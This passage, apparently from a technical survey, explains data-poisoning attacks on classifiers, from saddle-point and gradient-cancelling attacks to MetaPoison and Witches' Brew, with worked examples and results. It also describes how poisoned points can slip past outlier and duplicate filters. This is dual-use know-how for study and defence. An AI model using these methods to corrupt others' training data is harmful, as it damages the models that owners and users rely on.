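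When the defender estimates the centres, the attacker can move them. The poisoning points drag one class centre, which rotates the line between the centres, and the filter then accepts points it would originally have removed. Moving a centre takes a lot of poison, and both image datasets still had low ceilings with ε at 0.05 or below. The proof that the attack approaches the ceiling doesn't cover this case, because the allowed set changes with the attacker's choices.

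Letting the learner move first can also make upper bounds looser in other problems. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) derives a similar bound for models that speed up database lookups, and finds that it is sometimes far above what the best attack achieves. It attributes the gap in part to letting the learner move first and to allowing duplicate poisoning points.

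### High loss without harm

Even a tight ceiling on combined loss can be a poor guide to test loss. Suppose that ε = 0.03 and the attacker compares two sets of poisoning points by the losses they leave after training:

| | Loss on clean data | Loss on poisoning points | Clean loss + 0.03 × poisoning loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.10 | 10 | 0.40 |
| Set B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.33 |

The method prefers A, even though B makes the clean loss, and so roughly the test loss, three times as high as A does. Most of A's score comes from poisoning points that the model has failed to fit. The inequality holds for both sets, but its two sides differ by ε times the loss on the poisoning points, which is 0.30 for A and 0.03 for B.

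The averaging model from the previous section shows that training loss can be a poor stand-in for test loss. Suppose 1,000 clean points are at 0 and the attacker adds 30 points anywhere between −10 and 10. Putting all 30 at 10 does the most harm possible, moving the average to 0.29 and raising the clean loss from 0 to 0.04. The combined score is 1.46. If the attacker instead puts fifteen points at 10 and fifteen at −10, the average stays at 0 and there is no harm, but the score is 1.50. Steinhardt and colleagues' algorithm would choose this useless attack. It would pick one end and take a small step towards it, which would give the other end the higher loss, and so it would keep alternating. U(0) is also 1.50, so the attack reaches the ceiling. A closed gap therefore proves that the attack maximises combined loss, but not that it does any harm.

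A poisoning point works only if the model shifts to fit it, and the learner makes that shift only if it lowers the training loss. When ε is small, the learner can often do better by fitting the clean data and ignoring poisoning points that conflict with it. So the attacker needs points that have low training loss under the trained model but raise its loss on test data. In the image experiments with true class centres, this happened without special effort. Except at small ε, the model fitted the poisoning points almost perfectly, and the clean loss came close to the ceiling.

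Koh and colleagues tested an improved version of the original algorithm on the Enron emails, with ε = 0.03 and a defender who discards the training points with the highest loss. Test error reached only 10.0%. They fixed the attack by choosing a bad model beforehand, whose parameters are the target parameters, and accepting only points that have low loss under it.

Another solution is to leave the poisoning points out of the attacker's score. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) maximises the clean training loss, with the labels of the poisoning points fixed in advance. The attacker and the learner then have different aims again, so Costa and colleagues replace the training run with its optimality condition, as Mei and Zhu had done, and get a non-convex problem. The attacks they found reduced accuracy on most of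 eight datasets, but proving that no better attack exists remained difficult. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) writes the data changes, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. Solving it gives the exact worst case instead of an upper bound, but they have done this only for small linear models, with the starting parameters and data order fixed.

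### Where clean training loss misleads

All of this depends on clean training loss being close to test loss. Steinhardt and colleagues use a theorem that bounds the difference. If the parameter vector has length at most ρ and every input has length at most R, then with 95% probability the two losses differ by at most about 3.2 ρR/√n for all such models at once. For 13,007 digits and ρR = 10, that is 0.28, nearly three times their reported upper bound of 0.1 on the loss. The theorem alone therefore guarantees little unless the parameters are small or the dataset is very large, but a defender with spare clean data can measure the difference for any particular attack.

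Training loss is a useless substitute for test loss when overfitting is extreme. A model flexible enough to memorise its whole training set has a combined loss near zero whatever the attacker adds, so harmless poisoning points get nearly the same score as points that ruin its test accuracy.

Regularisation, which penalises or limits large parameters, reduces overfitting and so brings training and test loss closer together. But when Koh and colleagues strengthened regularisation in a model trained on the Enron emails, using a filter based on distance from the class centres, their attacks generally became more harmful. The more restricted model could no longer fit both the clean and the poisoning points, and it did worse on the clean ones. They take this as a sign that their attacks don't work by exploiting overfitting.

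Targeted attacks fail for another reason. The inputs that matter may be nothing like a typical training point. Suppose one email in 10,000 is an invoice from the company that the attacker wants to harm. Raising the loss on each of those invoices by 5 adds only 0.0005 to the average clean loss, so an attacker who maximises that average gains almost nothing by targeting them. A backdoor may not affect the clean loss at all, because the clean data don't contain the trigger. The attacker could measure the loss on the chosen inputs instead, but then the attacker and learner would again be optimising different functions, which would bring back the bilevel problem. Koh and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for indiscriminate attacks.

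### Which data resist poisoning

The gap between the digits and the IMDB reviews raises the question of whether some datasets are hard to poison or whether researchers simply hadn't found the right attack. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran four leading attacks, including the saddle-point method, on linear models without any filter. For a given dataset, the attacks mostly did about equally well. Between datasets, the results for the best attack on an SVM at ε = 0.03 differed enormously:

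| Dataset | Error before | Increase, in percentage points | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 6 against 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Digits, 1 against 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits, 4 against 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
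| Enron, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The last two columns describe the data along the direction that the clean model uses to tell the classes apart. Separation is the distance between the class averages, spread is the standard deviation within the classes, and reach is the width of the set of allowed poisoning points. The attacks were least effective on datasets with well-separated, compact classes and a short reach.

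Suya and colleagues support this with an exact result for a simple case, in which each class follows a bell curve on a line and the classifier chooses only a cut-off and which side is positive. The best attack places points only at the two ends of the allowed range, each labelled as the class on the opposite side. If the range is wide enough, the attacker can make the classifier swap which side it calls positive. If the range is narrow and the classes are far apart, the attacker can only shift the cut-off through a region with few points.

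For general data they prove a ceiling, using the same inequality as Steinhardt and colleagues but without running an algorithm. They take the model trained on clean data and add ε times the highest loss that the reach permits:

> test error after the best attack ≤ clean loss of the clean model + ε × (loss permitted by the reach)

With the hinge loss, the permitted loss is 1 plus the reach. At ε = 0.03, a reach of 4 adds 0.15 to the ceiling, while a reach of 100 adds 3.03, which makes the ceiling uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. A low ceiling can therefore show that a dataset is safe, but a high one doesn't show that it is vulnerable.

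A model's accuracy before the attack was a poor predictor of its vulnerability. Suya and colleagues made the filtered Enron set by removing the 3% of emails nearest the decision boundary. This cut the initial error to 0.2%, but poisoning did as much damage as before. The Adult model started with an error of about 20%, and poisoning raised it only slightly.

These findings also help explain why the best attack still worked on Enron despite outlier filters. With the two filters from Steinhardt and colleagues' experiments, the attack raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8%, compared with 2.9% to 34.8% without filters. The filters shortened the reach enough to raise separation ÷ reach from 0.01 to 0.11, but they left separation ÷ spread almost unchanged, so the classes overlapped about as much as before.

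Better features may help more. Suya and colleagues trained linear models to distinguish trucks from ships, using features from image networks at different stages of training. As the features improved, both ratios rose and the attacks did less damage, with a correlation of −0.98 between each ratio and the increase in error. This assumes that the network supplying the features is free of poison. Suya and colleagues caution that they have shown a correlation across a small number of datasets, and that the ratios can't predict how much error the best possible attack would cause.

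## 2018–2021: Choosing the bad model first, then the points that produce it

Koh and colleagues' attacker first picks a bad model, then looks for poisoning points that would make the victim learn it. This reverses the order of the attacks described so far, which start with poisoning points and work out what model will result. The bad model's parameters are the target parameters, θ*, which Koh and colleagues call decoy parameters. Mei and Zhu's attacker also had a target, but had to keep retraining the model because it changed whenever the data did. Holding the parameters fixed at θ* leaves only the poisoning points to find.

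### Finding a target within reach

A useful target must have a high test error and be a model the victim could learn. With ε = 0.03, nearly all training points are clean, so if the target fits the clean data badly, the victim will probably learn some other model.

To find a target, Koh and colleagues train a model on the clean data and pick out test examples on which it does poorly. They flip the labels of these examples, add one or more copies of each to the clean data, and train the target model on the combined data. The target tends to do badly on the test set because it has learned wrong labels for some of the test examples.

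Its loss on the clean data can't rise very far. Write θc for the model trained on the clean data alone and Dflip for the flipped examples. Because θ* has the lowest total loss on Dc and Dflip together, its total is no higher than that of θc:

> |Dc| L(θ*; Dc) + |Dflip| L(θ*; Dflip) ≤ |Dc| L(θc; Dc) + |Dflip| L(θc; Dflip)

Losses are never negative, so the inequality still holds without the second term on the left. Dividing by |Dc| gives

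> L(θ*; Dc) ≤ L(θc; Dc) + (|Dflip| ÷ |Dc|) × L(θc; Dflip)

The last term is small if there are few flipped examples and the clean model has a fairly low loss on them. The second condition is plausible because a model that has a high loss on the original label is already close to predicting the opposite one. For example, if the clean model has an average loss of 0.10 on 1,000 clean points and 0.8 on 50 flipped examples, the target's clean loss is at most 0.14.

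The experiments followed this argument only loosely. Koh and colleagues used up to 33 copies of each flipped email, which sometimes made Dflip larger than the clean training set. The selection rule in their appendix also uses the flipped email's loss instead of the original's. They relied on trying many targets. For the Enron emails, they produced 99, dropped any that had both a lower test error and a higher training loss than another target, and built attacks for the remaining 48.

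The flipped examples serve only to construct the target, and the victim model never trains on them. They make poor poisoning points. When Koh and colleagues adapted an earlier label-flipping attack to add flipped test emails directly to the training data, the error on Enron rose by only 2 percentage points at ε = 0.03.

### Cancelling the clean gradient

If the loss is strictly convex, the victim learns θ* exactly when the gradient of the combined loss is zero there:

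> ∇L(θ*; Dc) + ε ∇L(θ*; Dp) = 0

The first term is a fixed list of numbers, which the attacker calculates once. It shows how strongly the clean data pull the model away from the target, and the poisoning points must pull equally hard in the opposite direction. There may be no allowed points that do this exactly, so the attacker gets as close as possible:

> minimise over Dp in F: ‖ ∇L(θ*; Dc) + ε ∇L(θ*; Dp) ‖²

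Koh and colleagues call this the KKT attack, after the optimality conditions it uses. The attack doesn't involve θ̂, so the attacker can adjust the poisoning points without training a model.

In the averaging model, suppose 1,000 clean points are at 0, the attacker may add 30 points between −10 and 10, and the target is an average of 0.2. The gradient for a point x is θ − x, so the clean and poison gradients cancel when 0.2 + 0.03 × (0.2 − x) = 0, which gives x = 6.87. Adding 30 points there moves the average to 0.2. The saddle-point attack in the previous section could instead put half its points at each end, which would not cancel the clean gradient.

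If the target is 0.5, the solution is x = 17.2, which is outside the allowed range. The attacker gets closest by putting every point at 10, which moves the average to 0.29, the most any attack can achieve. An unattainable target can therefore still lead to a good attack. In experiments, Koh and colleagues also found that aiming for an ambitious target sometimes did more harm than exactly reaching a modest one.

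For a linear SVM, the gradient of a point that falls short of the margin is −yx, so the sum of gradients is linear in the features of the poisoning points. Once the attacker has decided how many points to give each class, the minimisation is convex and standard software can solve it. Koh and colleagues tried seven splits between the classes for each target and tested each resulting model. With 48 targets, they had 336 models to test, in addition to the 99 training runs that produced the original targets. This takes considerable computation, but the number of models doesn't grow with the number of poisoning points or possible positions for them.

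An attacker with a fixed list of 1,000 candidates could calculate each one's gradient at θ* once, then look for the thirty whose gradients together come closest to cancelling the clean gradient. There would still be 2.4 × 10⁵⁷ possible sets, but comparing two of them would require adding up their gradients instead of training two models.

When the loss isn't convex, the gradient can be zero at parameters that training never reaches. A later attack, Gradient Canceling, still applies the same condition to deep networks.

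### Why two locations are enough

The poisoning points enter the condition only through the sum of their gradients, so any two poisoning sets with the same sum at θ* produce the same model. Koh and colleagues used this to prove that an attacker needs only two distinct points, one in each class, to poison a two-class SVM or logistic regression model. If m allowed poisoning points can make the victim learn certain parameters, so can copies of two points, with at most m copies in total.

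The proof for an SVM considers the poisoning points of one class. Those beyond the margin contribute nothing to the gradient of the loss, so the attacker can drop them. The proof replaces the rest with copies of their average. Each point that falls short of the margin contributes −yx, and the average also falls short because its score is the average of the points' scores, so the sum stays the same. The average must also pass the defender's filter, which it does if the allowed region for each class is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

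In logistic regression, a point's gradient also depends on how badly the model fits it, so the replacement is a weighted average. Suppose the target model gives scores of 0 and −2 to two points labelled +1. Their loss slopes are 0.50 and 0.88, so the second point gets more weight, and the combined point has a score of about −1.28 and a slope of 0.78. Matching the original pair's total gradient then takes (0.50 + 0.88) ÷ 0.78, or about 1.77 copies. This is less poison than the original two points, but a real dataset can't contain a fraction of an email, so the result is exact only if fractional copies are allowed. The theorem also assumes that the filter stays fixed, but most real filters change slightly when the poisoning points move. For an SVM with k classes, the number of distinct points rises to k(k − 1).

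At ε = 0.03, the attacker on Enron adds about 124 emails, each with 5,116 word counts. Optimising the emails separately means adjusting some 634,000 numbers, but placing them all at two locations reduces this to 10,232. It also reduces the gradients the influence attack needs in each round from 124 to two.

Concentrating the points also helps them get past some filters. A filter that removes points far from their nearest neighbours will keep a poisoning point that has dozens of copies beside it. Many points in one place also influence training more than a single isolated point, so their loss tends to be lower, which helps them pass filters that remove high-loss points. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but Koh and colleagues point out that adding a little random noise would make the copies differ.

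### Repairing the saddle-point attack

At small ε, the saddle-point attack can fail because the model never fits the high-loss points that the attacker adds, and a loss filter then removes them. Koh and colleagues fix this by letting the attacker choose only points whose loss under the target model θ* is below a fixed threshold (0.25 in their experiments). The chosen point has a high loss under the current model and a low loss under θ*, so a gradient step that reduces its loss tends to move the model towards θ*. If the model gets close to θ*, it will fit the poisoning points well and the loss filter will keep them.

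The gradient-sum attack can use a similar constraint. Normally the attacker can't know which points a loss filter will remove, because that depends on the model the defender learns. But if the attack works, that model will be close to θ*, so the attacker can check each point's loss under θ* instead.

The saddle-point version is still limited to indiscriminate attacks, but it handles many classes easily because it chooses the class of each point as it goes. On all ten handwritten digits, it raised the error from 7.5% to 13.7% against the loss filter at ε = 0.03.

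### Results against five filters

Koh and colleagues tested each attack against five filters separately. Two were the class-centre filters from Steinhardt and colleagues' experiments. The other three removed, respectively, points far from their nearest neighbours, points that a model fitted poorly, and points far from the main directions of variation in the data. Each filter removed the most unusual 5% of points in each class. An attack's score was the lowest test error it caused against any of the five filters, so a high score required it to work against all of them.

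With 3% poison, the best attacks raised the test error of a linear SVM from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB film reviews. The influence attack was too slow to run on IMDB at all. On Enron, the three attacks compared as follows:

| Attack | Error when the attacker knows the test set | Error when the attacker doesn't | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 10.9% | 286 minutes to reach 17% error |
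| Gradient-sum (KKT) | 22.6% | 16.5% | 27 seconds to reach 17% error |
| Improved saddle-point | 23.7% | 19.0% | 28 minutes to reach 23.0% error |

The gradient-sum attack reached a given error over 600 times as fast as the influence attack, even though only the influence attack used a graphics processor. The saddle-point attack took 28 minutes to reach that error because it had to process its whole first target before it produced a result. Trying all the targets takes longer.

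The middle columns matter more for a realistic attacker, who rarely knows the exact test set. Koh and colleagues simulated this by using the clean training data wherever the attack would otherwise have used test data. The influence attack then kept about half of its increase in error over the initial 2.9%, the gradient-sum attack kept 69%, and the saddle-point attack kept 77%. The influence attack probably lost the most because it adjusts its points directly to raise the loss on the 1,035 test emails, while the others use those emails mainly to choose a target.

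All three attackers still knew the clean training data and the victim's learning method. When the victim used logistic regression, or trained its SVM with a single pass over the data, the attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter greatly reduced the damage. This makes sense because the check against θ* is reliable only if the victim learns a model close to θ*. The damage also depended on the dataset. At ε = 0.03, the influence attack raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8% but had almost no effect on the digits 1 and 7.

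### Moving towards the target one point at a time

The gradient-sum attack comes with no guarantee about how close the victim's model will get to the target. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, gave one for a different procedure. Their attacker trains a model θ on the current data and adds the point with the largest value of

> ℓ(θ; z) − ℓ(θ*; z)

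The attacker then retrains and repeats. The difference is largest for points that the target fits much better than the current model does. In the averaging example, with the model at 0 and the target at 0.2, the difference is 0.2x − 0.02, so the attacker puts the first point at 10. Twenty points there bring the average to 0.196. The gradient-sum attack used 30 points to reach 0.2 only because the attacker had fixed that number in advance.

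Suya and colleagues measure the distance to the target by the same difference, taking its highest value over all possible points. After T poisoning points, they prove that

> distance ≤ (regret + total clean loss of θ* − total clean loss of θc) ÷ (γT)

where γ is a constant for the given target and task. With suitable regularisation, the regret grows only as fast as log T, so the distance shrinks towards zero as the attacker adds points. The target must be attainable, meaning that some training data would produce it, and the loss must be convex. The bound also supports Koh and colleagues' preference for targets with low clean loss, since those need fewer points.

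Suya and colleagues also proved a minimum number of poisoning points for reaching a target exactly. If another model θ fits the clean data better than θ* does, the poisoning points must make up the difference, and each can contribute only so much. Without regularisation, the bound is

> number of points ≥ (total clean loss of θ* − total clean loss of θ) ÷ (largest value of ℓ(θ; z) − ℓ(θ*; z))

This holds for every θ, so the attacker or defender can try several values and keep the highest lower bound. In the averaging example, comparing the target of 0.2 with θ = 0 shows that the attacker needs at least 10.1 points. Comparing it with models closer to 0.2 raises the bound to nearly 20.4, so the attacker needs at least 21 points. Twenty-one points are enough, because placing them all at 9.72 gives an average of 0.2.

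In the experiments on linear SVMs, the proven minimum was sometimes close to what the attack used and sometimes only half of it:

| Attacker's goal | Points used | Proven minimum | Points used ÷ clean points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: reverse all predictions for one group | 1,866 | 1,667 | 12% |
| Digits, 1 against 7: 5% error | 1,737 | 874 | 13% |
| Digits, 1 against 7: 10% error | 5,458 | 3,850 | 42% |
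| Dogfish: 10% error | 32 | 15 | 1.8% |
| Dogfish: 30% error | 169 | 83 | 9.4% |

The minimum applies to the model the attack produced, so a different model with the same error might require fewer points. The victim also had no filter, yet the digits still required far more poison than the 3% that Koh and colleagues allowed.

In the Adult row, the attacker wanted the model to classify everyone in one group of low-income people as high-income, and only had to choose a target model that makes those errors. The indiscriminate attacks don't use this advantage of target models.

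Suya and colleagues compared their attack with the gradient-sum attack, using the same targets and numbers of points. The two did about equally well in indiscriminate attacks on SVMs, but the gradient-sum attack often failed on logistic regression. For one group in the Adult dataset, the victim model still classified 95.8% of the group correctly after the gradient-sum attack, compared with 0.5% after Suya's attack. The logistic loss makes the gradient-sum problem non-convex, so the solver can get stuck. Suya and colleagues also suggest that trying to match the target exactly with too few points can go wrong, whereas their attack only tries to bring the model closer to the target with each point.

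The guarantee reintroduces some retraining. The attack compares candidates within a round without any training runs, but it trains one model per poisoning point, so the Adult example took over 1,800 runs. Adding two copies of each chosen point halved the time on the digits and lowered the attack's success rate by at most 0.7%. Suya and colleagues also suggest replacing each full training run with a gradient step, as in the saddle-point attack.

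### Poisoning a linear classifier without a model

Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, argue that an attacker on a linear classifier doesn't need to solve a bilevel problem at all. Their attack, Beta Poisoning, uses neither the victim's model nor its training data. The attacker takes a separate sample of one class and looks for the place where its points are most dense, as measured by

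> density at x = average of exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² ÷ h) over the sampled points xᵢ

The constant h is the average distance between the sampled points. The attacker then labels the point at x as the other class. To make the search easier, the attacker writes x as a weighted sum of a few real examples and adjusts only the weights. Fifteen examples were enough for handwritten digits with 784 pixels, and thirty for colour photographs with 3,072 pixel values.

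A linear classifier can't separate a small region in the middle of a class from the rest of that class, so it must either misclassify the poisoning points or shift its boundary and misclassify real ones. The bilevel solution in Cinà and colleagues' two-dimensional illustration is instead far from the dense regions of either class. Yet in their experiments on SVMs and logistic regression, the density attack did about as much damage as the gradient-based attacks, and sometimes more when regularisation was weak.

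The density attack was also much faster. It created 100 poisoning points against an SVM that separates 4s from 0s in 11 seconds, compared with 123 seconds for the attack of Biggio and colleagues. Against logistic regression on photographs of frogs and ships, it created 75 points in 9 seconds, while the gradient-based attack took 4.7 hours. The density attack also worked on problems with three classes.

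These results support a narrower claim than the one Cinà and colleagues make. The timings are for poisoning points that make up 20% of the whole training set (ε = 0.25), and the clean training sets had only 300 or 400 images. Koh and colleagues allowed an eighth as much poison. With so little poison, each point has to change the model a lot, and a point in the middle of a class probably has less influence than one at the edge of the allowed region. Cinà and colleagues also compared their method only with random label flips and older attacks that retrain repeatedly, not with the gradient-sum attack, which already took the victim's model into account without an inner training run. Their results therefore don't show that an attacker can ignore the model without losing effectiveness.

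The victims also had no defence. As the first section described, Gulciftci and Gursoy identified these points without error on two image datasets. One of their checks flags a point if its average distance to the nearest tenth of the dataset is unusually small, and the other flags a point if it is too close to the centre of the opposite class. Both were 99.4% accurate on CIFAR-100, a harder image dataset. Gulciftci and Gursoy chose the thresholds that gave the best accuracy, which a real defender couldn't do without knowing which points were poisoned, and they left attacks designed to evade the checks to future work.

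Clustering therefore protected Koh and colleagues' points from filters that remove isolated points, but exposed Cinà and colleagues' points to a filter that removes crowded ones. The second kind of filter might not work as well against a small attack. If only 3% of the data are poisoned, at least 70% of the points in the tenth of the dataset nearest to a poisoned point must be clean, which increases its average distance to those neighbors.

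### When the best positions are known in advance

For one simple model, a proof can rule out most possible poisoning points before any search. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* studies a straight line that predicts where a key, such as a customer number, appears in a sorted list. The database looks near the predicted position, so a larger error makes the lookup take longer. To raise the line's mean squared error, an attacker inserts extra whole-number keys between the smallest and largest real ones. Each inserted key shifts every later key's position by one.

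A formula gives the best line, so retraining takes almost no time. The difficulty is the number of possible positions, since keys can span billions of whole numbers. The first theorem shows that the most harmful single key is always right next to a real one, unless inserting a key does no harm. As the inserted key moves across a gap between two real keys, the error only rises, only falls, or falls and then rises. It is therefore highest at one end of the gap, so the attacker has to check at most two positions per gap. Earlier researchers had observed this pattern without proving it.

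The second theorem extends the result to several keys. In the best attack, every inserted key touches a real key, either directly or through an unbroken run of other inserted keys. If a run touched no real key, moving it left or right would increase the error. With ten real keys spread over a range of 1,000 and three keys to insert, the theorem cuts the number of sets to check from about 160 million to at most 1,330. That count still grows quickly as more keys are inserted, so an exact search is practical only for small problems.

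The theorem doesn't show that repeatedly adding the best single key gives the best set, and the paper has a counterexample. With real keys at 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, this greedy attack inserts 12 and then 10, but the best pair is 37 and 38. In 3,000 small cases where the optimum was known, the greedy attack always reached at least 93% of the highest possible error.

The paper also proposes a simpler pattern, with at most one block of inserted keys at each end of the range and one in between. The best attack of this form matched the optimum in all 3,000 cases, but there is no proof that it always will. The related theorem covers only an easier problem, in which duplicate keys are allowed and the slope of the line is fixed.

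## 2017–2021: Deep networks and short stretches of training

The attacks with guarantees in the previous two sections need a convex loss, and the influence formula needs a model at a minimum. Deep networks usually meet neither condition. For example, even the one-parameter loss (θ² − 1)² has minima at 1 and −1, and its gradient is also zero at 0, which is a peak. An attacker who looks for a zero gradient could find any of these three points, while the victim's model ends up at whichever minimum is downhill from its starting point. In a deep network, the starting point is random and training often stops before reaching a minimum.

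The size of the Hessian is another obstacle. Hessian-vector products avoid storing the full matrix, but the resulting gradient is accurate only if training has come very close to a minimum, as Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues point out in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017). Deep networks take too much computation to train that precisely after every change to a poisoning point.

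### Running the training steps backwards

Muñoz-González and colleagues stopped requiring θ̂ to minimise the training loss. They defined it instead as whatever parameters the model has after T steps of gradient descent. Each step is an explicit formula,

> θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ; Dc ∪ Dp)

where η is the step size, so the chain rule gives the derivative of the final parameters with respect to the poisoning points. This technique, unrolling, treats the training steps as one long computation and differentiates through them. It needs neither a minimum nor an inverse Hessian.

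In the averaging model, suppose nine points are at 0 and the poisoning point is at x. The fully trained parameter is x/10, so moving the point by 1 moves the parameter by 0.1. With η = 0.5, each training step is

> θₜ₊₁ = 0.5 θₜ + 0.05x

Moving the point by 1 therefore directly shifts the result of the last step by 0.05. The second-to-last step also adds 0.05, but the last step halves this to 0.025. The third-to-last step's effect is halved twice, to 0.0125. Together, the three steps give 0.0875, or 88% of the true effect.

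The attacker starts with the test gradient at the final parameters and works back through the steps, adding up these contributions. This requires the parameters from every step, and storing them can take too much memory for a large network. Back-gradient optimisation, which other researchers had developed for tuning training settings, recovers them by undoing the updates. It adds the last gradient step back to the final parameters to get the previous ones, then repeats this for each earlier step. The earlier parameters are still unknown when each step is undone, so Muñoz-González and colleagues calculate the gradient at the later ones, which gives nearly the same result if the steps are small.

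In tests on spam filters trained on only 100 emails, indiscriminate attacks raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30%, and that of a small neural network to 25%, when poisoning points made up 15% of the whole training set (ε ≈ 0.18). In a similar test on ransomware detection, the network was about as vulnerable as the linear models. The method also handles more than two classes. In one attack on a logistic regression model for all ten digits, fewer than 40 poisoning points among 1,000 clean images raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50%, mostly because 8s were misclassified as 3s.

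Ten poisoning points among 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6 hardly changed the error of a deep network with about 450,000 parameters, whereas the same number raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%. Muñoz-González and colleagues concluded that deep networks seemed more resilient to poisoning, but they called these experiments preliminary. They had tried one deep network, with ε = 0.01 and five random splits of the data. The attack may also have failed because of a poor search, which adjusted one point at a time and followed a single training run that a newly trained network wouldn't repeat.

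### Two steps ahead from many starting points

*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) reported targeted attacks that worked on deep networks trained from random starting parameters. In one example, the attacker slightly alters some of the dog pictures in the training set, without changing their labels, so that the victim's model classifies one target image of a bird as a dog.

The attacker can't know the victim's starting parameters or data order, so Huang and colleagues used surrogate models, which the attacker trains to stand in for the victim's. Poison made with a single surrogate overfitted to that model and had little effect on others, so they kept 24 surrogates at different stages of training. For each update of the poison, they copied every surrogate, trained the copy for two steps on data that included the poison, and measured its loss on the bird with the label "dog".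 They differentiated through the two steps to get the gradient of this loss with respect to the pixels of the altered pictures, averaged the gradients over the 24 copies, and used the result to adjust the pixels. Between updates, each surrogate trained for one more pass over the data, and any that had finished training started again from new random parameters.

In the averaging example, looking two steps ahead captures 75% of the full effect when η = 0.5, but only 2% when η = 0.01. If the curvature is the same in every direction, the short look-ahead shrinks every component of the gradient by the same factor, so the attacker still moves the poison the right way. In a deep network the curvature varies, so a short look-ahead underestimates changes that build up slowly in directions the data barely constrain.

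Huang and colleagues argue that most of the useful gradient comes from the first few steps, while a longer calculation adds numerical error and fits the poison too closely to one training run. Their experiments mostly support this. One step did worse than two, two to nine did about equally well, and twelve did slightly better. Adding surrogates helped up to about 24. Restarting the surrogates from new random parameters raised the success rate from 51% to 60%.

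They tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. With 500 altered pictures, or 1% of the training set, between 40% and 90% of victims' networks gave the target image the attacker's label, depending on the type of network and the pair of classes. The success rate fell most when the share of altered pictures dropped from 1% to 0.1%, although a single altered dog picture occasionally worked. Crafting 500 pictures took about six hours on one graphics processor. If the victim only continued training a network that the attacker already had, about 25 altered pictures were enough for a 100% success rate.

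The poison also worked on types of network that the attacker hadn't used to make it:

| Attacker's surrogates | Success on a small convolutional network | Success on ResNet20 | Success on VGG13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 90% | 48% | 87% |
| ResNet20 | 72% | 72% | 85% |
| VGG13 | 56% | 26% | 49% |

Poison can transfer well from one network to another but poorly in the other direction. Poison crafted on ResNet20 worked better against VGG13 than poison crafted on VGG13 itself, but poison crafted on VGG13 rarely worked against ResNet20. Huang and colleagues also attacked Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose users cannot see its model or training method. With 0.5% of the training set altered, more than 15% of the resulting models made the intended error.

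These results show that deep networks are vulnerable to targeted attacks, but they don't settle the question Muñoz-González and colleagues had raised about indiscriminate ones. When Huang and colleagues used their method to try to reduce overall accuracy, the error rose by only a few percentage points. Reducing overall accuracy requires changing the predictions for many images, whereas a small change to the model can be enough to change the prediction for one image.

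### When the crafting loss stops falling

Huang and colleagues judged their attacks by training new victims. In one experiment, they saved the poison at intervals while crafting it and trained 20 new victims from scratch on each saved version. The success rate kept rising up to 200 updates, even though the loss used to craft the poison levelled off after the first 25. This loss was the surrogates' average loss on the target after the two look-ahead steps, and a value below zero means that the model gives the target the attacker's label. It fell only from about 9 to 4, so by this measure the attack had failed and further updates looked pointless.

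This is probably because the poison moves the model slightly towards the error at many points in training. Two steps are too few to cause the error, but the effect builds up over thousands. The gradient of the crafting loss was therefore useful for improving the poison, even though the value of the loss was a poor guide to whether the attack would work or when to stop.

Training a single new victim isn't a reliable test either. For one target bird, Huang and colleagues trained 300 victims on the same poisoned data, and only about half made the error. They then crafted the poison six times from different random seeds and trained 300 victims on each set. The six sets had almost identical effects, so most of the variation in this case came from the victims' training.

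They also crafted 5,000 pictures together and gave the victims a random 500 of them, which worked better than crafting 500 directly. So the pictures didn't need the complete set to work, unlike the mislabelled emails in the five-neighbour example, which do no harm until there are three of them. This helps an attacker who posts many pictures online but can't control which ones enter the training set.

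### Making the gradients point the same way

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a way to craft such poison with far less compute. The attacker's loss, A(θ), is the model's loss on the target image with the label the attacker wants. Training on the target image with that label would lower A directly. Their attacker can't add this image and label to the training set, but can alter other images so that they produce a similar gradient.

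Suppose the victim takes one training step, from θ to θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ; Dc ∪ Dp). To first order, the attacker's loss becomes

> A(θ′) ≈ A(θ) − η ∇A(θ) · ∇L(θ; Dc ∪ Dp)

If the angle between the two gradients is less than 90°, their dot product is positive, and the victim's step lowers the attacker's loss as well as the training loss. For example, if ∇A is (1, 0), the training gradient is (0.6, 0.8) and η is 0.1, the attacker's loss falls by about 0.06. If the training gradient is (−0.6, 0.8) instead, the attacker's loss rises by about 0.06.

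The attacker takes one trained model, keeps its parameters fixed, and alters the poisoning images to maximise the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

> cosine = (∇A(θ) · g) ÷ (‖∇A(θ)‖ × ‖g‖)
>
> where: g = the sum of ∇ℓ(θ; z) over the poisoning points z

The cosine depends only on the gradients' directions. Geiping and colleagues ignore gradient length because it changes greatly during training, and no fixed set of images could match it throughout. When they tried to match length too, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 91% to 61%.

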